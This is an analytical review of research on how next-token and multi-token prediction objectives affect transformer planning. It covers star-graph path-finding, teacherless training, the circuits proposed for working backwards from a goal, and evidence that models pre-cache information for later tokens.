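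Writing the path from goal to start removed the difficulty almost completely, because each node then has only one possible predecessor and the model only has to follow edges. So GPT-2 large can learn the look-ups with next-token prediction when the path is written in this order. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy on graphs of several sizes when the path is written from start to goal, and finds the first node hard to learn in isolation.

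### Teacherless training

Teacherless training removes the shortcut by replacing each correct node in the input with a dummy token, while keeping the targets the same. In the example, the model has to predict 9, 3 and 7 from only the graph, the start and the goal. It also generates its answer from dummy tokens, without reading its own earlier output.

The method solved several graphs on which next-token prediction had failed. GPT-2 large also reached 98.8% accuracy on graphs with two paths of ten nodes. During training on the five-path graphs, the model learned the nodes near the goal first and the first step last, as expected if it was working backwards.

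Results were much worse for the models trained from scratch. The 12-layer transformer solved only the smallest graph, with two paths of five nodes, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the model couldn't fit even the training data and its accuracy was zero, which is worse than a next-token model that guesses a path and copies it out correctly. Hiding the answer makes planning necessary, but it also removes the easy targets that a model can learn first. GPT-2 large may have done better because of its size or its pretraining, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

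Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder effect in three-digit addition. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than the standard method, and training with the answer's digits reversed needed slightly fewer still.

Unlike teacherless training, multi-token prediction leaves the correct nodes in the input, so the first prediction head can still use the shortcut everywhere except at the start. But at node 5, the second head has to predict 3 before the model has seen 9, which it can't do by following a single edge. In this example, node 3 is one look-up back from the goal, so the extra target trains the first stage of working backwards.

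### The objective or the format?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) confirmed the failure with a six-layer transformer and 2 million training examples. None of 11 runs learned the task, even with only two paths. Frydenlund then looked for causes other than the training objective, starting with the order of the edges in the prompt.

When the prompt kept the edges of each path together, models trained with next-token prediction solved two-path graphs in every run, but five-path graphs in only 9% of runs. When the prompt also named the goal before listing the edges, they solved graphs with two to five paths in every run. A transformer of this kind can't revise what it computed at earlier positions, so seeing the goal first may help it read the graph. But keeping each path together also allows a shortcut, because the model can find the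 goal in the list of edges and jump back a fixed number of positions to the first step. These runs show that the format matters, but they don't show that the models learned to follow edges backwards.

With shuffled edges, putting the goal first made no difference. Frydenlund next added training examples that repeated the same graph with a different goal, to discourage memorising accidental patterns, but the ordinary transformer still failed. A model with a separate encoder, which can read the whole graph in both directions before answering, learned three-path graphs in up to 45% of runs with next-token prediction. With four paths, a larger version succeeded in one of ten runs, and no version learned five-path graphs. A model that read the prompt and the answer in both directions, and was trained to fill in hidden nodes, succeeded in at least 91% of runs at every size once it had more layers.

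Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution to the task with shuffled edges, so the failures don't come from a limit on what the architecture can compute. The solution is complicated because information can only move forwards through the prompt, so it needs one rule for when the next edge of a path comes later and another for when it came earlier.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million examples, with new graphs throughout. Standard next-token prediction still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data isn't the cause. It began to work when the edges of each path appeared in order, even with edges from other paths between them. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from connecting edges that the prompt lists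 out of order.

Frydenlund also kept the edges shuffled and hid some of the correct nodes in the answer, or replaced them with random ones. This made the task learnable with next-token prediction, though success became rarer as the graphs grew. In the example, hiding 9 means the model has to find 3 by working back from 7, which takes one look-up. Finding 9 takes two look-ups, so the model can learn to do one before it has to chain two.

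Frydenlund concludes that too much help during training causes the failure, because it prevents the model from learning the search in smaller steps. He also argues that training can restore those steps without removing the shortcut. On this view, the original claim about next-token prediction is unfounded or at least very limited.

The masking result is compatible with both accounts. Masking keeps the next-token target, so predicting one token at a time can't be the whole problem. But it works by withholding part of what teacher forcing normally supplies, and Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing too. They accept that special workarounds exist for star graphs, but argue more broadly that the same failure could affect tasks such as writing a story, where the author has to settle the resolution before describing the conflict. They don't test this on stories.

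The failure is best explained by how the objective interacts with the task. In a star graph, only one token requires planning, and every later token is trivial once that token is known. Shuffling the edges makes the planning difficult. Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to tasks without these features, and there is little evidence so far that it does. Within the original format, though, changing the objective can be enough to fix it.

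### Star graphs and binary trees

Huang and colleagues provided the most direct evidence by training matched models with different numbers of targets. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter model reached 100% accuracy with two-token prediction and 500,000 training examples. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. They saw a similar pattern when they varied model size. Each result is an average of three runs. All the models generated answers one token at a time with the first prediction head.

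A model could do well on graphs this small without learning to follow paths. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe how a model might memorise the answer's position for each ordering of the edges, whatever the labels are. Two paths of five nodes have eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders. With 500,000 examples, each order would appear about 12 times. The next-token model could have used the same shortcut and still failed, so the difference between the objectives is real. But 100% accuracy on this graph doesn't prove that the model learned a general procedure.

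A larger test makes that explanation implausible. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model with 25 million parameters on a million graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. Each graph has 20 edges, which can be listed in more than $10^{18}$ orders. The next-token model reached 97% accuracy on the training graphs but only 20% on new ones, the same as guessing. The model trained with three-token prediction reached 100% on both.

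Huang and colleagues also used binary trees to test whether multi-token prediction helps only by countering the shortcut. These trees branch at every node along the way, so the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Here next-token prediction did improve with more data and larger models, but multi-token prediction remained better in most settings, especially with limited data or small models. They conclude that countering the shortcut doesn't fully explain its advantage, which they trace in star graphs to a circuit that works back from the goal.

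The trees may also have shorter paths than the star graphs. If the "5-node" trees have five nodes in all, their longest path has only three nodes, and finding the first step takes a single look-up back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan had predicted that paths this short would be easy to learn. Next-token prediction might have improved because the search was shorter, rather than because the shortcut was missing. Tests on deeper trees would distinguish between these explanations.

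Huang and colleagues warn that a fixed graph shape allows only a finite number of problems. With half a million examples and about 10 million parameters, a model trained with next-token prediction might memorise them all and score perfectly on the test. They therefore consider comparisons with less data or smaller models more meaningful. Memorisation is a serious concern for the trees, since a five-node tree has only four edges, which can appear in just 24 orders. The concern also applies to multi-token prediction, whose lead with limited data could come from learning to search sooner or from memorising these few arrangements sooner.

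### Countdown and 3-SAT

Huang and colleagues obtained very different gains on their two other planning tasks, the Countdown number puzzle and 3-SAT.

| Targets per position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27% | 10.40% |
| 2 | 60.36% | 28.17% |
| 3 | 63.20% | 69.50% |
| 4 | 62.09% | 63.10% |
| 5 | 62.75% | 82.83% |
| 6 | 63.17% | 82.00% |
| 7 | 64.93% | 87.47% |

The model had 5.3 million parameters and trained on 50,000 3-SAT formulas, each with seven variables and 45 clauses. Memorising the test problems is an implausible explanation, because seven variables allow 280 different clauses, and there are vastly more ways to choose 45 of them than there were training formulas. Guessing would rarely work either, because there are 128 possible assignments and, if the clauses are random, a formula that has a solution usually has only one or two.

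Teacher forcing probably creates a weaker form of the shortcut in this task. Once the model has seen six correct values, any clause those values leave unsatisfied determines the seventh. The model has to predict the first value without seeing any others. If each value is one token, seven-token prediction trains the model to predict the whole assignment before it sees any part of it, as teacherless training does. That could explain why accuracy rises so much as the number of targets approaches seven, although it drops from three targets to four.

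In Countdown, seven targets added 4.66 percentage points, while two added almost nothing. An expression that combines four numbers needs at least seven tokens for the numbers and operators, and often brackets too. Shorter windows may therefore miss the parts of the answer that would help most with the first choice. Some of the small differences between the Countdown scores may be noise, especially since each is the best score during training. The 3-SAT scores come from the end of training.

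### Other ways to look ahead

Standard multi-token prediction gives less consistent results on larger star graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested an added loss that trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. On graphs with five paths of five nodes each, this was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Multi-token prediction failed even with four prediction heads, in both the parallel design and DeepSeek's sequential design.

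The sequential result is not surprising, because the module that predicts the second node receives the correct first node as input and can use the Clever Hans shortcut. The parallel result is harder to reconcile with the 100% that Huang and colleagues achieved on graphs of the same shape with three-token prediction. One possible reason is that they used linear prediction heads. A head that is a full transformer layer can do some of the work of finding a later node, which leaves less for the trunk to learn. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different numbers of labels and possibly different amounts of training.

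Frydenlund also found that ranking worked better than his two other ways of predicting several future nodes. His ranking method puts the remaining nodes on the correct path in order, above all nodes on other paths. At the start of the path, the loss therefore directly trains the model to rank the correct first step above the alternatives, and it also provides information about every later node.

The supply of training graphs matters for these methods too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested models that learn to predict their own next internal state. It used the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs, whereas Ahn and colleagues had generated new graphs for every batch when they tested joint prediction of several tokens. Joint prediction did worse on the fixed set than in Ahn and colleagues' tests, and the paper attributes this to the difference in training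 data. It also reports that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the methods that predict several steps more reliable. Predicting several steps ahead can therefore make the right solution easier to find, but a model may still overfit before finding it.

### Tasks with many correct answers

Many tasks that call for planning have several correct answers, unlike a star graph, which has only one. In the 2025 paper *Roll the Dice and Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues designed small open-ended tasks in which a model has to produce answers that are valid, varied and absent from its training data. In one task, the model learns a graph of parents and children and has to output two siblings followed by their parent, even though it is easiest to choose the parent first.

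Teacher forcing creates a similar shortcut here. Given both siblings, the model can look up their parent, so predicting the parent teaches it little about how to choose siblings that share one. In another task, the model must list edges that form a closed loop when put in the right order, which also requires planning before the first edge.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that teacherless training and diffusion models, which generate a sequence by refining it as a whole, produced more original and varied answers than next-token prediction. This supports looking ahead even on problems that don't have a single hidden solution. It is only indirect evidence for Gloeckle and colleagues' multi-token prediction, because teacherless training and diffusion change the model's input as well as what it has to predict.

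## What circuit does the longer objective build, and why does the shorter one miss it?

Huang and colleagues attribute the success of multi-token prediction on star graphs to "reverse reasoning", a circuit that starts from the goal and looks up the node before it. In their account, the second target trains the first half of this circuit directly, while next-token prediction pushes the model away from it. The claim about the second target is well supported for the small model they analyse, but the claim about next-token prediction is much weaker because the proof leaves out part of the loss.

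### A worked example

The theory covers a star graph with two paths of three nodes each. The prompt lists four edges as pairs of tokens, followed by the goal and the start node, ten tokens in all. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the goal is 0 and the start is 3. The answer is 3, 6, 0, and the hard step is choosing 6 rather than 7.

The model has two layers with one attention head each. Every layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the original tokens and the results of each layer stay in separate blocks. In the first layer, each position fetches the token before it.

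| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Fetched by the first layer | – | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The last position now holds 0, the goal. In the second layer, it matches this 0 to the original token at position 4 and copies the 6 that the first layer put there. This works for any labels because the token before the goal in the edge list is always the node that leads to it.

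Another 0 appears at position 9, where the prompt names the goal. The token before that 0 is just the end of whichever edge comes last in the list, so the circuit has to ignore it. The second layer does this with a penalty on position 9. In this example the last edge is 3→6, so both 0s follow a 6 and the penalty makes no difference. If the list had ended with 7→2, a model without the penalty would have divided its output between 6 and 2.

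A model can also work backwards in its written output. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a task in which the model must find the path from the root of a tree to a goal. The model writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, which requires only one layer with two attention heads. In the star graph task, the model must write the first step immediately, so it has to do all the backward look-ups inside its layers.

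### How it differs from the induction circuit

Like the induction circuit, Huang and colleagues' circuit uses a previous-token head in one layer and matches content in a later one, though they do not make this comparison themselves. The two circuits differ in where the later layer uses the fetched tokens.

| Second layer | Induction circuit | Reverse reasoning circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Current token | Token before the current one |
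| Key | Token before each position | Token at each position |
| Value | Token at each position | Token before each position |
| Output | Token after the match | Token before the match |

The previous-token head changes the queries and the values here, whereas in the induction circuit it changes the keys. The change to the queries is necessary only because the prompt puts the goal just before the start node. The change to the values makes the circuit follow an edge backwards.

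Given the same edge list, an induction head at the final 3 would copy what follows earlier 3s. Both 7 and 6 follow a 3, and this rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Starting from the goal removes the ambiguity, since only one edge leads into it.

### Gradient decoupling

Write $Z$ for the ten tokens as one-hot vectors, $S^{(1)}$ for the attention weights in the first layer, and $S^{(2)}$ for those in the second. The subscript $T$ selects the last position. In the simplified model, the outputs of the two prediction heads are

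$$f_1 = S^{(2)}_T S^{(1)} Z, \qquad f_2 = S^{(1)}_T Z.$$

The first prediction head uses both layers, but the second uses only the first layer's output, so its loss sends a gradient to the first layer alone. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. The first layer can learn from the second target even when the second layer is still untrained.

In this task, the second target is also very easy to find. It is the goal, which comes two tokens after the start node and has just appeared in the prompt at position 9. The first layer can predict it by attending one token back, which is the step the circuit needs.

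At the start of training, the last position gives each of the ten tokens a tenth of its attention. The goal appears at position 9 and once in the edge list, so each copy supplies half of the probability that the model assigns to it. The gradient raises a position's attention score by its share of that probability, minus the attention it already receives. For the previous token, the rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{10} = \tfrac{4}{10}.$$

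Huang and colleagues assume that each of the eight positions in the edge list is equally likely to hold the other copy. The average rate for those positions is then

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{10} = -\tfrac{3}{80}.$$

The score for the previous token therefore pulls ahead at an initial rate of $\tfrac{4}{10} + \tfrac{3}{80} = \tfrac{7}{16}$. The proof shows that the lead keeps growing until all the attention goes to the previous token. A lead of 5 over every other position already gives it 94% of the attention.

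The goal can in fact appear only as the second token of an edge, so four of the eight positions each hold it a quarter of the time and the other four never do. The lead's initial growth rate is then 3/8 at the first four positions and 1/2 at the other four. The average is 7/16, so the previous token still leads.

Once the first layer has learned this step, the second layer's problem is much simpler, because its query is already the goal and the correct answer is at the position where the goal appears in the edge list. Training on the next token raises the scores for matching labels without limit and increases the penalty on position 9. In the toy calculation for induction heads, each half of the circuit needs the other before it can learn, but that is no longer the case here.

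The proof does not apply to the children's stories. In the proof, the second target trains a previous-token head because the goal is always one token back. In the earlier example, "and then A B smiled at", the second target at "then" is B, but the token before "then" is "and", which does not help to predict B. If two-token prediction strengthens previous-token heads on stories, it must do so in another way.

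### Does next-token prediction push the other way?

Huang and colleagues argue that next-token prediction starts by lowering the score for the previous token. An untrained second layer spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions, so the next-token output is an average of what the first layer fetches. More first-layer attention to the edge list helps predict 6, because the 6 appears there, but attention from the last position to position 9 does not help, because position 9 always holds the goal. The gradient therefore shifts attention from the previous token to the edge list, the opposite of what the circuit requires.

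This argument covers only the hard step. Next-token training also includes the last step, where the model is given 6 and has to predict 0. In the loss that Huang and colleagues define, 6 takes the place of the start node at position 10 and the correct answer is at position 9, so looking one token back is right. The proof leaves out the loss term for this step.

The proof also simplifies the average over graphs. The gradient of a log loss is divided by the probability the model gives to the correct node. The proof treats this probability as the same for every graph, but it depends on where the node appears in the edge list, because more positions can attend to an early token than to a late one. The table compares the proof's method with an exact average over all orders of the edges.

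| Part of the loss | Proof's method | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| Second target | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Next token, hard step | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| Next token, last step | +0.049 | +0.109 |

*Initial rate of change in the score for the previous token, calculated from the definitions in Huang and colleagues. A positive rate favours the circuit.*

With the exact average, the hard step raises the scores for the previous token and the token two places back by about the same small amount, 0.009, so it doesn't clearly push towards the circuit or away from it. The last step clearly favours the previous token, but this may be an artefact of the simplified loss. In ordinary generation, the model appends 6 to the prompt instead of overwriting the start node, which would put the goal two places back.

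In this model, next-token prediction initially gives the first layer a weak signal rather than steering it away from the circuit. The signal averages about 0.06 for its two steps, compared with 0.40 for the second target. Huang and colleagues found that their trained next-token model developed neither half of the circuit. The first gradient step is not enough to explain that failure, and the cause may lie later in training.

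### The circuit fails on the last step

The circuit in the proof gets the first step right but fails on the next. After the model writes 6, the last position holds 6 instead of 3. The first layer ignores content, so it still fetches the 0 from position 9. The second layer again finds 0 at position 4 and returns 6, so the model writes 3, 6, 6.

Huang and colleagues derive this error in an appendix, which contradicts their statement elsewhere that the circuit's total loss is close to zero. If the circuit's attention weights have size $\gamma$, the loss on the last step is about $\gamma - 1.1$, and this step has a weight of one quarter in the total. With $\gamma = 10$, it contributes about 2.2, almost as much as the total loss of 2.3 for a model that guesses uniformly among the ten labels.

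The paper also states that the error leaves almost no gradient, so the circuit could remain stable despite it. That cannot be right, because the loss on this step rises in proportion to $\gamma$, and the model could lower it by shrinking its weights. The mistake comes from overlooking a factor in the gradient, one over the probability of the correct answer, which grows as fast as the other factors shrink. Training on the full loss would therefore push the model away from this exact circuit.

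A complete solution has to treat the two steps differently. An ordinary transformer could use reverse reasoning for the first step and an induction head for the second. The induction head would find an earlier 6 and copy the 0 after it. The simplified model cannot form an induction head, because the keys in its second layer come only from the original tokens.

This restriction also limits how far the theory can explain failures in ordinary models. Bachmann and Nagarajan's next-token models followed a path almost perfectly once they had its first step. If they did so with something like an induction circuit, they already had a previous-token head. They lacked a way to start the search from the goal, which a missing previous-token head would not explain.

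### Other assumptions in the proof

In the proof, the model is trained in two stages, first on only the second target, then on only the hard next-token step with the first layer frozen. In practice, all the losses act at once. Separating them is probably a mild simplification at the start of training, since the second target gives the first layer by far the strongest signal. Whether the layers would still converge if trained together is an open question.

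The first layer's content weights are also fixed at zero, so it can attend only by position. This seems fairly harmless for the second target because the labels are random, and the start node's label shows only that the goal's label is different. The restriction matters more on the last step, where the model must detect that the current token has changed.

The second target trains attention only from the last position. The proof therefore assumes that attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, which lets position 4 learn to fetch the 6 before it. Huang and colleagues liken this to rotary position embedding, a common method that encodes relative distance. In the proof, every position ends up attending to the one before it. In the model they trained, attention was sharp at the two positions the circuit needs and diffuse elsewhere, so training seems to have produced a related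 but different solution.

The most important assumption is that the second prediction head reads the first layer's output. Huang and colleagues chose this after examining trained weights. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream also carries that output to the top, where a prediction head can read it, but the output of every later layer is mixed in, so the second target trains those layers too.

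The linear prediction heads that Huang and colleagues used cannot move information between positions, unlike the heads in Gloeckle and colleagues' models. With the latter, the second head could retrieve the goal itself on this task, so the trunk would get little training pressure to learn that step.

On a path of three nodes, the second target is the goal itself, but on a path of five it is the middle node, two look-ups back from the goal. Two-token prediction still reached 100% accuracy on graphs with two five-node paths, which the proof doesn't explain. Learning the search in stages could explain it, but that is a different advantage from having the answer one token back.

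### Attention in a larger model

Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a standard transformer with eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 25 million parameters. They trained it on graphs with five paths of five nodes, where three-token prediction generalised to new graphs and next-token prediction did not.

When it produced the hard token, the next-token model attended mainly to the start node, especially in layers 7 and 8. The three-token model attended mainly to the goal, most strongly in layers 3 and 4. These results are averages over the eight attention heads and 544 test graphs.

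These maps are consistent with reverse reasoning, and the early attention to the goal leaves several layers for the look-ups that follow. But they don't rule out other methods, because any method that solves the task has to read the goal. For example, a model could search forwards along all five paths and choose the one whose end matches the goal. Averaging over attention heads also hides what each head does, and Huang and colleagues report no ablations on this model.

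The larger model cannot be using exactly the circuit from the proof. Its prompts name the start before the goal, and its answers begin by repeating the start. In the example Huang and colleagues print, the prompt ends with 49 and 18, and the answer is 49, 63, 31, 73, 18. When the model has to predict 63, the goal is neither the token just before its current position nor one of the three nodes it is trained to predict there (63, 31 and 73).

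The order in which the nodes appear inside the model would be better evidence. If the model works backwards one node at a time, a probe should find 73 in the residual stream at an earlier layer than 31, and 31 at an earlier layer than 63. Replacing the model's representation of 73 with that of a node on another path should then change its first step to the first node of that path. If the model searches forward instead, the first nodes of all five paths should be represented before it selects one. Running these tests on both models would also show whether the next-token model traces any part of the path back from the goal.

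### When the graph is stored in the weights

An earlier theory explains a different kind of planning. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained each model on paths through a single graph with 100 nodes. The prompt names only a start and a goal, so the model has to store the graph's edges in its weights during training. The hard part is joining pieces of different training paths. If the training data include a path from A to B and another from B to C, the model should be able to produce a path from A to C.

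Their simplified model has one layer, and its attention is fixed by hand on the goal. The score for moving from the current node $i$ to node $k$, with goal $j$, is the sum of two tables:

$$\text{score}(k) = M_{i,k} + V_{j,k}.$$

The first table, $M$, records which nodes follow which, and the second, $V$, records which nodes lead to which goals. Next-token prediction fills in only the connections that appear in the training paths. To predict the token after next, the model multiplies its next-node scores by a third table, the transfer matrix. Zhong and colleagues show that training on this second target pushes the matrix towards a record of the graph's edges.

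Suppose one training path runs 1→4→7→9, and the model has seen the edge 5→7 elsewhere. At node 1, the second target is 7. The transfer matrix contains both 4→7 and 5→7, so a higher score for either 4 or 5 as the next node makes 7 more likely two steps ahead. The gradient therefore raises the score for 5 in both tables. In $V$, the higher score correctly records that 5 can lead to 9, though no training path showed it. In $M$, it suggests an edge from 1 to 5, which may not exist.

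The weights of trained models match this prediction. In $V$, the average weight was 0.89 for connections that appeared in the training paths, 0.61 for true connections that did not appear but that the second target should in theory let the model learn, and −1.21 for false connections. In $M$, the false edges that the theory predicts had an average weight of only 0.13, compared with 2.57 for real edges, so the useful effect was much larger than the harmful one.

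The gains in accuracy were modest. Zhong and colleagues grouped the test problems by how many edges separate the start from the nearest node that appeared on a path to the goal in training.

| Edges to a known node | Next-token | Two-token, parallel | Three-token, parallel | Two-token, sequential | Two-token, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 85.5% | 83.4% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
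| 2 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 62.2% | 67.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 36.1% | 34.6% | 31.9% | 43.8% |
| All test paths | 89.3% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 90.9% | 92.1% |

*Averages over 50 graphs for the first two rows and 200 for the next two. The last column is the version with a six-layer transfer module.*

With two targets, the parallel design helped only on problems at least two edges from a known node, and with three targets only on those at least three edges away. Both versions did worse on the easier problems, which make up most of the test set, so their overall accuracy fell. On Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, the parallel design did worse than next-token prediction at all five training set sizes. With the smallest training set, two-token prediction scored 42.4% and next-token prediction 45.6%.

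The modified version gives the transfer module the correct next node as an extra input and replaces the module's single matrix with a transformer. With the extra input, the module no longer depends on an uncertain prediction of the next node, and the average weight for real edges in the transfer matrix rose from 0.82 to 4.01 while other entries stayed near zero. The same input would allow the Clever Hans shortcut in a star graph, but here it helps the module record the edges reliably, which improves what the rest of the model learns.

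Model width also affected the result. On graphs with 300 nodes, a model 120 dimensions wide scored 50.1% with two-token prediction on the problems two edges from a known node, compared with 56.2% with next-token prediction. At 320 dimensions, two-token prediction scored slightly higher, at 57.5% to 55.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the two targets conflict when the model has fewer dimensions than the graph has nodes.

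In this theory, the second target works through the next-node scores, which is the reverse of gradient decoupling. The second target's gradient reaches both tables that next-token prediction trains, so it adds false edges along with true connections. Huang and colleagues note that the earlier analysis is largely qualitative and includes no formal comparison with next-token prediction. That analysis gives the direction of each contribution to the gradient, but doesn't prove what the model eventually learns.

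Because the theory fixes the attention by hand, it also cannot explain how a model learns to use the goal. Zhong and colleagues based this choice on trained one-layer models, which learned to attend to the goal under both objectives. In their task, many nodes along a path have several outgoing edges, so knowing the goal helps predict the next token at many steps. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model to attend to the goal if doing so helps often enough on the training paths. In a star graph, the goal matters for only one token in each answer.

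## Do models trained only on the next token compute for later ones anyway?

Models trained only on the next token do prepare for later ones to some extent. Next-token training rewards this preparation, and experiments have found it on an artificial task, in arithmetic and in rhyming verse. Since next-token training can teach a model to look ahead, the results on small tasks concern how easily it learns to do so. In ordinary text, the measured effect is small for small models, and findings from rhyme differ on how much larger models plan.

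### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

Next-token prediction scores one prediction at each position. But attention lets later positions read the hidden states at earlier ones (the vectors in the residual stream after each layer), so a later loss also depends on what the model computed earlier. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Since every position shares the same weights, the full gradient adds up the contributions from each use:

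$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each position to predict its own next token, while those with $j > i$ train it to compute information that helps predictions at later positions. In the invented-name example, a previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at position 11, and the loss at position 50 trains the head to do this.

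*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an earlier hidden state might help a later prediction. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the current one. With breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to serve later ones. A previous-token head could be either, since the preceding token also helps to predict the next one.

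Gradients from later positions train a model to look ahead, but more weakly than an extra prediction target does. A second prediction head has to predict a token before the model has seen the one in between. In next-token training, the later position already has the correct intervening tokens, so earlier preparation lowers its loss only when the next token is still hard to predict from them. In a star graph, those tokens make nearly every later token easy to predict, so the later losses provide almost no training signal at the position where the model should plan.

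### Training with the later gradients blocked

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models without the $j > i$ terms. Later positions could still read the earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer affected how the model computed those states. If a model trained this way does as well as an ordinary one, the task doesn't require pre-caching.

They first built a task that does require it. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The correct output is

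$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the model only has to repeat $x_n$. When it is on, the model has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs. A two-layer model can compute one sine at every position in its first layer and add up the previous ten in its second. Computing the sine at each position is pure pre-caching, because it doesn't affect the output there. Without pre-caching, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

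| Training | Switch on 1% of the time | 10% | 30% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Later gradients blocked | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

*Wu and colleagues' losses, divided by the probability that the switch is on. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.*

The ordinary models learned the task even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Linear probes confirmed the method. The hidden state contained the sine for the current position after the first layer, but the sines for earlier positions only after the second.

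On ordinary text, blocking the gradients hurt performance much less. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with blocked gradients, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The blocked model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit at this size.

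This comparison shows how well a model can do without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still use much of its computation for it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained another model that read its earlier hidden states from the frozen ordinary model, so its own computation only had to serve the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens barely reduces the ordinary model's accuracy on the current prediction.

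They then repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards, the gap between ordinary and blocked training grew with size, which they take as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. The trend is suggestive, but these models started from published checkpoints that already had ordinary training. The blocked models may have kept some pre-caching from that training, and part of the gap may come from the disruption of changing the training method. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation over greater distances.

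Arithmetic depends on pre-caching far more. A model with the GPT-2 architecture multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy after ordinary training and 26% with blocked gradients. Wu and colleagues also trained models on numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so the model can use their positions for calculation. Longer padding improved the ordinary model but reduced the blocked model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

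The padding result suggests that next-token training can teach a model to calculate at otherwise idle positions through the loss at later positions alone. If that also happened at the pause tokens in the polynomial task, it could help explain why pauses didn't clearly widen the lead of multi-token training.

### Why reading a later token is not enough

Another test for preparation is to try to read later tokens from a model's hidden states. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) took single hidden states from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and inserted them into an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out the information. At the best layer, the model's prediction for the token after next matched its original prediction more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

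The figure looks more impressive than it is because Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they supplied that token before asking for the one after it. With a linear probe, which used only the hidden state, accuracy was about a quarter for most kinds of token. The information also fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used linear probes on three larger models and found that the probes predicted tokens eight positions ahead in general text no better than a guess based on token frequencies.

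Even when a probe can read a later token, the model may not be using that information. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many of the later numbers but the task needs no planning. They define planning causally, with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

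In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already represent Austin at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would be planning purely for a later token, because predicting the next token, "is", doesn't require the answer.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), one of the few studies to compare the two training objectives directly, reports that on a path-finding task, both next-token and multi-token models carried a good deal of information about later tokens before producing the next one. On a task based on a formal grammar, the information mostly concerned the next few tokens. This suggests that next-token training can produce look-ahead when a task requires it, though the study again measured what information the models carried, not whether they used it.

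### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a convenient test because the position of the rhyme is predictable and the words before it have to lead there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues approximated the model's MLPs with a separate network of 30 million features, each active on few inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. They used this network to trace which features led to each word, then tested their account by changing those features in the original model.

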